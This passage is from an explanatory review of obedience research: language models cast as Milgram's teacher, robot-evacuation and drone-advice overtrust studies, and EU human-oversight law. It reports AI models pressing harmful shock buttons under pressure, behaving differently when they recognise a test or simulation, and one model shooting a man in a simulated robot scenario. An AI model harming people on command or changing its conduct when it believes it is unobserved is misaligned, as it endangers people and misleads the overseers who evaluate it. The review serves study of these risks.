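Aher, Arriaga and Kalai pursued the first aim in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023, first released in 2022). A program wrote most of each session's record in the third person, stating, for example, that a Ms. Wagner was sitting at a panel of 30 switches. The model wrote what she did next, and the program continued from there. The researchers created different participants by changing the surname and title. In one record, the learner pounds on the wall at 315 volts and Ms. Wagner asks the experimenter what to do. He tells her to treat silence as a wrong answer, and she presses the stop button.

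Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. Pihlakas and Dagohoy point out that the model, text-davinci-002, predates modern safety training.

The model may have repeated accounts of Milgram's experiment from its training data. Aher and colleagues say a model should ideally have no data from the experiment it simulates, but this is hard to ensure when someone else has trained it on a vast collection of text. They therefore also invented a new scenario of destructive obedience. This prevents a model from copying Milgram's figures, but it may still copy the sequence of events in his experiment, in which a scientist insists, a victim protests and an ordinary person carries on.

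Another of their experiments suggests that improving a model can make it worse at simulating human participants. When they had recent models such as GPT-4 simulate people estimating obscure quantities, including the melting point of aluminium, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer. The researchers suspect that training models to be truthful caused this. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could similarly distort an obedience experiment by making simulated participants refuse where real ones would continue.

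### Eleven models and twelve buttons

Pihlakas and Dagohoy pursued the second aim by testing 11 open models, which anyone can download and run. They addressed each model as a teacher called Alice. The learner, Bob, was a set of fixed replies to 12 numbered shock buttons. He calls the first two shocks barely perceptible, says "Ouch" after the fifth and sixth, calls the next two very painful, and asks to stop after the ninth and tenth. After the 11th he no longer responds. The model had to begin each reply by stating whether it pressed the button or refused, and could then add comments.

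The experimenter had five prods, ending with Milgram's claim that there is no other choice. Unlike Milgram's experimenter, this one never returned to the first prod, so the session ended after six refusals in total.

The researchers varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- The software either kept the model's comments in the conversation or deleted them, leaving only a list of presses and refusals.
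- The last prod was either Milgram's or a threat to shut the model down.
- The model either decided about every button, or the software pressed each odd-numbered one and recorded the press as the model's own.

Each model went through 30 sessions in each condition, for a total of 2,640. The reported figures add up to 800 sessions (30%) in which a model pressed the last button. In the condition closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no forced presses, models did so in 65 of 330 sessions (20%). Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the final shock, but this describes each model's most obedient sessions better than its typical ones.

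| Model | Pressed the last button in the condition closest to Milgram's (of 30) | Average last button in that condition | Pressed the last button in all conditions (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 11.9 | 230 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 15 | 10.4 | 202 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 10.8 | 183 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 7.4 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 9.0 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 8.2 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3.5 | 11 |
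| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 5.3 | 7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 4.1 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |

Three models account for more than three-quarters of the final shocks. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models are also fairly small and rarely finished. The overall rate of 30% mostly reflects which models the researchers chose.

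### Did the prods work?

In the condition closest to Milgram's, Pihlakas and Dagohoy found that most language models that refused a button kept refusing it until the prods ran out. For nine of the 11 models, the first button they refused was on average less than one button before the one at which they finally stopped. Pihlakas and Dagohoy conclude that language models give in to pressure much as people do, but their data support this for only two of the models.

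Gemma is the clearest case of full obedience without a binding demand. Its averages imply that it went to the end without refusing in 15 of its 30 sessions, and that in the other 15 it refused and no prod changed the outcome.

LFM2 behaved more like a reluctant participant. It typically first refused around the ninth button, then continued to the end after about two prods. The smaller gpt-oss model often gave in too. These cases are the closest the study comes to showing a demand treated as binding, if a written refusal counts as a sign of wanting to stop.

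The eight conditions do not show how much the experimenter's authority added to the models' obedience. In every condition, the experimenter ordered the next shock and insisted on it, so no model was free to choose the shock level or instructed by someone without authority. The closest thing to a test of authority was the shutdown threat, which made almost no difference. Models pressed the last button in 31% of sessions where the script included the threat and 30% where it did not. But the threat was the fifth prod, so a model that refused fewer than five times never received it.

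### Missing comments and lost refusals

Deleting the model's comments had a larger effect. Models pressed the last button in 36% of sessions when the software deleted their comments and in 25% when it kept them. DeepSeek-V3 never reached the last button in the condition closest to Milgram's, but it did in 18 of 30 sessions when the only change was that its earlier comments were deleted. The researchers ran no significance tests, but that difference is far too large to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma together accounted for about two-thirds of the overall increase.

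Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that a language model tends to continue whatever pattern is in its context, so a long run of presses makes another press more likely regardless of what pressing means. That is plausible, but deleting the comments also removes any doubts the model had written down, so its later replies can't build on them. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Forced presses raised the rate from 26% to 35%, which the researchers' idea would also predict. But the forced presses cut the number of decisions the model made from 12 to six. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of quitting at each decision. It would reach the end in 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of sessions with 12 decisions and 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% with six, even if the forced presses had no influence on it.

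The experiment may have missed some refusals. If the software couldn't find a clear choice in a reply, it discarded the reply and asked again, and the next answer might be a press. This mainly affected the two gpt-oss models, which gave unreadable replies about a third of the time or more in every condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals but haven't checked. If they are right, the 183 final shocks from gpt-oss-20B overstate its obedience.

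The researchers also report that models expressed distress in their comments while continuing to press, as Milgram's participants had, but they haven't counted how often. Written distress is weaker evidence of conflict than sweating or trembling, since a model may write it only because it suits the scene. Several models went further when the software deleted their comments, so the comments may still affect what a model does.

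### Told to imagine being human

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, reported much higher obedience in his interview with Calcalist. His team gave the teacher's role to several AI agents, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, and told them that a real student was in the next room. In 79% of the 80 runs, the agent went all the way to 450 volts.

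This figure is hard to interpret because, if a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI system, the team instructed it to imagine that it was human. Ben-Zion stresses that they didn't tell it what to decide. But the instruction set aside one kind of refusal and changed the question to what the model would do if it were human. A model that imagines being a person in Milgram's laboratory may write what such a person would do, and Milgram's best-known result is that most participants obeyed. The figure may therefore reflect how the models portray people more than what they would do as agents.

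The results for Kimi suggest that such details matter. Kimi-K2.5 never pressed the last button in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's 240 sessions. If Ben-Zion's team divided their runs evenly among the four models he names, the other three could account for an overall obedience rate of at most 75%, so Kimi must have gone to 450 volts at least a few times. The two teams may have used different versions of Kimi, and their scripts differed.

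Afterwards, the team asked the agents to judge their own actions, and the agents consistently rated higher voltages as less moral. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood their actions were wrong and went ahead anyway. The ratings show that the agents can make the right moral comparison when asked. They are weaker evidence that the agents were making any such judgement during the session, when their task was to run a memory test. Milgram's businessman, by contrast, was visibly in conflict while he was giving the shocks.

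### Recognition, role-play or susceptibility

Milgram's experiment is so famous that a model could recognise it from the shock machine and the prods, then act out the result it has read about. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) develops a way to test this kind of explanation. The method would suit obedience well, though the five effects for which Bose reports complete results do not include it.

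Bose's clearest example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing several others, who are secretly working with the experimenter, all give the same wrong answer. About a third of the time, people go along with the group. Bose gave language models this task and changed three parts of it independently:

| What changes | How it helps to explain conformity |
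|---|---|
| The prompt names the experiment, or presents it as a routine task | An effect that needs the name suggests recognition |
| The task uses Asch's lines, or invented strings of symbols | An effect that disappears with the symbols suggests recall of the original |
| The prompt describes the model as agreeable, as disagreeable, or not at all | An effect that needs the description suggests role-play |

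The three models Bose tested conformed in fewer than 1% of trials when the prompt neither named nor described Asch's experiment, whether the task used his original lines or unfamiliar symbols. A model that is simply susceptible to group pressure should conform even under these conditions. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83% of trials with the lines and 39% with the symbols, while the two Llama models still hardly conformed. In some replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then gave the group's instead.

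The larger Llama model showed a different pattern when an agreeable character was added to the named experiment, conforming in 46% of trials with the lines but only 4% with the symbols. This looks like recall of Asch's study. The character was described as valuing group harmony highly, which is close to an instruction to agree, and Bose accepts that the model may have been following instructions rather than playing a role. The name "Asch" could also hint at what to do. A researcher could check this by giving the task a misleading name and seeing whether the model follows the name or the task.

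Bose's results make it a serious possibility that models recognize the experiment in obedience studies too, but they can't show that recognition explains those studies' results. Different effects followed different patterns even in the same model. For example, when gpt-oss-120B estimated quantities after seeing an arbitrary number, the number swayed its guesses about invented quantities but not about known facts, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

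Pihlakas and Dagohoy's results also count against the simplest version of the objection. If all the models had been acting out Milgram's result, they should have gone to the end in roughly two-thirds of sessions. But in the condition closest to his, completion rates ranged from zero to 93%, with eight of the 11 models at or near zero. Some models might have recognised the experiment and refused because they had learned its moral, so recognition could also make a model look safer than it is.

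Recognising a test can push a model's behaviour in either direction. Bose cites research in which models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the situation as unreal. A Romanian news report, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot* (2026), describes the opposite effect in an experiment with a simulated armed delivery robot. In seven of ten runs, GPT-5.6 shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker, but it did so in only one of ten when the researchers said that the events were a simulation. Nobody had ordered the model to shoot, so the experiment did not test obedience, but it shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on whether it takes the victim to be real.

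To adapt Bose's design to obedience, researchers would compare Milgram's shocks with an unfamiliar harm, such as turning down a stranger's heating one degree at a time, and would name the experiment in only half of the sessions. They would also need sessions in which nobody insists that the model continue. Susceptibility to authority would be indicated if the model still did more harm under insistence when the harm was unfamiliar and the experiment was not named.

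### Evidence about models and about people

Comparisons within one model are more useful than overall obedience rates for the second aim, learning how AI agents respond to instructions. DeepSeek-V3 had the same chance to recognise Milgram's experiment whether or not the software deleted its comments, so recognition alone can't easily explain why it went so much further when they were deleted. The finding is also relevant to real agents, because developers often shorten an agent's record of earlier steps to save money and space. But Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested only open models and turned content filtering off, so their obedience rates may not apply to commercial systems.

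These studies are much weaker evidence about people. Running 30 sessions with one model is closer to testing one person 30 times, wiping his memory after each session, than to testing 30 people. Giving the model a new surname each time does little to change that. In this sense, the 2,640 sessions contain only 11 different participants.

The models also stopped at different points from people. All 40 men in Milgram's first experiment went to at least 300 volts. In the condition closest to his, five of the 11 models first refused, on average, at around the sixth button or earlier, when Bob had said nothing worse than "Ouch". MiniMax often refused to press the first button. Three other models typically first refused at the ninth or tenth button, around Bob's first request to stop, which is closer to the pattern Packer found in people.

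Even a close match with human results would be hard to interpret. Many explanations for people's obedience involve things a model may not have, such as embarrassment at defying someone to their face. A model could match the human obedience rate without any of them, because its training data includes accounts of what people did.

Models may still help researchers prepare experiments. Aher and colleagues suggest that simulations could inform the design of costly studies. A trial run might reveal, for example, that a prod makes no sense as a reply to a common objection. To find out whether models can also predict obedience, researchers would have to record a model's predictions for a new experiment before running it with people. A test in which an experimenter and a robot give conflicting instructions would be a good candidate, provided that no results are published before the model's training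 ends.

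## What follows for people who supervise automated systems or take instructions from them?

People who work with automated systems can be in one of three positions. A worker takes instructions from software, as a courier does from a delivery app. A supervisor approves or stops what a system proposes, such as closing that courier's account. An operator uses a machine to carry out a human commander's orders.

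In any of these positions, people may follow the machine because they feel they have to, which is obedience, or because they think it is probably right, which is deference. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, is a problem of deference. The difference matters when choosing safeguards, because a right to refuse does little to help people who think the machine is right.

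### Following a robot out of a fire

Paul Robinette and colleagues tested how far people trust a robot in an emergency in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

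The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. They all followed it, even those who had seen it fail. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the alarm, and some still followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

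Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, suggests that people think robots know more than they do and never make mistakes. This explains the volunteers' behavior better than the researchers' suggestion that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The volunteers presumably wanted to get out, and the robot was pointing to a way out, so following it did not go against their wishes. The volunteers who headed for the blocked room may have come closer to obedience, if they doubted the robot and went anyway.

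The robot had also guided the volunteers since they arrived, so some may have assumed following it was part of the study. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Seeing a machine fail in calm conditions may therefore do little to stop people from following it under pressure.

### Workers directed by software

The experiments on AI supervisors and on robots in charge of dull work most closely resemble the situation of people who take instructions from automated systems. In most of them, people complied less with the machine than with a human. This may not mean that a delivery app has less authority than a human dispatcher, because the participants had little to lose by refusing, whereas a courier who turns down an order can lose income.

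Some app-based workers told Human Rights Watch that ratings, bonuses and other algorithmic pressures pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work (*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, 2026). In a report by Eurofound, an EU agency, over 40% of platform workers described intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and "gamification", the use of game-like rewards at work (cited in Europinione, *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma*, 2026).

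The threat of a penalty can make people comply without any respect for authority. If a courier follows a machine's instruction because she fears for her rating, her compliance isn't evidence that she considers the instruction binding. People obeyed machines less than humans in the laboratory, but that difference may disappear in her job, because she loses the same amount of money whether a machine or a person withholds her bonus.

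The file-renaming experiment lasted 80 minutes, but a courier may take instructions from one app for years. She may learn when its instructions tend to be wrong and trust it less, or get so used to accepting them that she stops checking. Single sessions can't show which is more likely.

### Supervisors who approve or stop a decision

A supervisor has authority over the machine, so experiments on advice fit the role better than experiments on obedience. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone-warfare task in which participants could always overrule a robot.

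In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot had said at the start that it could be wrong and that the decisions were the participant's.

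| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer on whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer was correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

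When the robot disagreed with a participant, it was right only if the participant had been wrong. In the laboratory, that would be about 28% of the time, so participants would have done better to ignore it. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

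Most of this was probably deference. In the laboratory, people who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. They were about as unsure after switching as before, so many seem to have been guessing and let the robot decide. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also switched more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, rather than out of deference to its authority. But participants rated the robot after the task, when those who had followed it had a reason to think well of it.

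These experiments can't show whether people trust a machine more than a colleague, because no participant got advice from a person. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right. A real supervisor who sees the results of her approvals could learn to discount a bad system, though she may have a long queue of cases and a manager who notices delays. The deaths were imaginary, but participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to switch, which suggests they took the killing seriously.

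### Operators between a commander and a machine

In Caspar's experiments, participants came close to this position when they passed recorded orders on to a human agent. When they commanded a robot, they made the decision themselves, so no round had them pass an order from above to a robot. That case matters because an operator who passes orders to a machine may be the last person able to refuse them.

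Military operators also face discipline and loyalties that volunteers don't, and the people they harm have not agreed to it. Lawfare's reviewer notes that people in Caspar's experiments may feel justified in giving shocks because they also receive them. In the 2016 study, participants who began as victims later gave more shocks if they had received more. According to the same review, Caspar found it very hard to raise disobedience to 30%, even after she stopped paying participants for shocks. The reviewer suggests that participants may have wanted to help a young experimenter get her results, which is a poor model of why soldiers comply.

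An operator may receive a machine's recommendation along with a commander's order. If both specify the same target, she has to distrust the machine and defy the commander to refuse. Holbrook's participants had no commander and Caspar's had no machine advising them, so their experiments don't show whether the two pressures together make refusal less likely than either alone. A machine could also make refusal easier if it identified the target as civilian, just as Milgram's participants found it easier to refuse when one of two experimenters told them to stop.

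### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the human oversight rule, which requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. In the wording on activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

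*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias because it concentrates on providers, the companies that supply the systems. Holbrook's results are another reason for doubt, since participants followed random advice from a robot that had told them it could be wrong. Warning people about their own tendency to rely on machines might work better than warning them about the machine, but the experiments didn't include such a warning.

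Article 14 does not apply yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

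The European Union's amending law left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but the Commission may limit its requirement for some AI systems in products if other EU rules protect people at least as well. Companies must already support their staff's understanding of AI, but the new wording doesn't oblige them to guarantee any particular level.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers work that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo organise through apps. Platforms must have enough people to oversee their automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive protects these people from dismissal or discipline for overriding a decision. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation of an automated decision and a review of a serious one. The platform must reply to a review request within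 two weeks.

The directive also bans automated systems that put "undue pressure" on platform workers, meaning those with an employment relationship. The rights to an explanation and a review also cover self-employed people. According to Human Rights Watch, the directive presumes that workers are employees if the company directs and controls their work, which should bring more of them under the ban.

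Protection from dismissal addresses a risk that was absent from the experiments, where no participant could lose her job by overruling a robot. The rule that a human must close an account doesn't require that person to think carefully about the case, so an overseer who accepts whatever the software recommends may still technically comply.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. According to Europinione, the four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Most countries still lack the full set of protections, though the Commission can take late governments to court.

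### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Most of the evidence for safeguards comes from experiments in which people gave the orders. Applying it to automated systems is largely an extrapolation.

| Safeguard | Main evidence | Tested with an automated system? |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit right to stop | A human experimenter reminded people that the choice was theirs | No, an extrapolation: robot studies included reminders but didn't vary them |
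| A named responsible human | Participants rated their responsibility when commanding a person or a robot | In part: the robot raised felt responsibility in one of two experiments, and nobody varied the naming |
| A second authority who can dissent | Two of Milgram's experimenters disagreed | No, an extrapolation |
| Contact with those affected | Human experimenters gave orders about near or distant victims | No, an extrapolation |
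| Training in justified refusal | Cadets and civilians responded to recorded orders or robot coaches | No, an extrapolation: these studies didn't train anyone to refuse |

The right to stop has the best evidence, because far fewer people in Würzburg killed the beetles when the experimenter said the decision was theirs. It probably protects people more against demands than against bad advice, because Holbrook's participants knew the decision was theirs and still followed the robot. The right also does little for a courier who loses money when she refuses an order.

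Naming a responsible human can backfire. When people objected, the Würzburg experimenter's reply included the words "I am responsible." If a company names a distant manager, the person at the controls may feel that the consequences are no longer hers. Naming the person who approves each decision avoids this problem but may not change what she decides. In one experiment, Caspar's commanders felt more responsible with a robot but ordered no fewer shocks.

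*EU AI Act human oversight* describes a rule that two people must separately confirm certain identifications before anyone acts on them, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is a weaker safeguard than Milgram's second experimenter, who openly told participants to stop. The rule also helps less if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 60% of the system's wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6), but the figure could stay close to 60% if they trust the software for the same reasons.

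Deciding before seeing the machine's answer may not be enough to keep judgements independent. Holbrook's participants decided first, and most still switched when the robot disagreed. A second reviewer should therefore be unable to see the system's answer until they have submitted a final decision.

Contact with victims reduced obedience in Milgram's laboratory, and contact with Slater's virtual learner had a similar effect. But Caspar's participants always saw the victim's hand when they commanded a robot, so that experiment can't show what contact adds when a machine does the harm. The Platform Work Directive provides some contact by giving workers a person to discuss decisions with. This may help a supervisor notice harm that the software doesn't record, but she may then favour workers who complain over those who stay silent.

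The evidence for training is the weakest. Neither the Air Force cadets with robot coaches nor the Belgian officer cadets with recorded orders refused more readily than civilians. But cadets and civilians already differed in other ways, and military training mostly doesn't teach people to refuse. The fire experiment also suggests that lessons from a calm classroom may not carry over to an emergency. A fair test would be to randomly assign some people to practise overruling a faulty system, then observe weeks later how they respond when it gives them a bad instruction under time pressure.

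Each of these safeguards depends on someone willing and able to step in. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal by a scholar named Green to move towards institutional oversight. Under this proposal, an organisation would have to justify and evaluate a system, which would also need democratic review and approval. This could stop some bad instructions from reaching workers, but someone would still have to deal with an approved system's mistakes.

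### When refusal blocks a correct instruction

Making refusal easier also has a cost, because people may refuse instructions that are right. Holbrook and colleagues accept that AI advice could save lives where it is more accurate than human judgement. How much a refusal costs depends on how accurate both sides are. Suppose a person is right with probability p and a system with probability q, on a question with two possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the system is right in this share of their disagreements:

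q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If a person is right 72% of the time and a system is right 90% of the time, the system is right in 0.252 ÷ 0.324, or about 78%, of their disagreements. A supervisor who always overruled it would be wrong in most of those cases. If the system only guesses, it is right in 28% of disagreements, and she should overrule it whenever she has no other information.

People who find it easier to refuse can still follow instructions they don't object to. In Würzburg, most people who were reminded of their free choice refused to kill live beetles but would still grind up dead ones, so they seem to have refused mainly what they objected to. This is reassuring if bad instructions feel wrong, but people may also refuse a correct instruction that feels wrong, such as one to leave a burning building by an unfamiliar exit.

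Guide robots could be useful because people's instincts in a fire are often poor. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, people often stay inside when an alarm sounds, or ignore a nearby exit in favour of the entrance they know. Encouraging them to argue with a robot could lead to deaths. Closing a courier's account can usually wait a day, so a supervisor who wrongly refuses to do it causes much less harm. Refusal should be easiest where a delay does little harm and a wrong decision is hard to reverse.

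A machine could also help people refuse its instructions at the right moments. Robinette and colleagues conclude that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). Holbrook's robot said only that it could be wrong, which gave participants no way to tell good advice from bad. A warning about a particular recommendation would be more useful, provided the system can detect its own mistakes.
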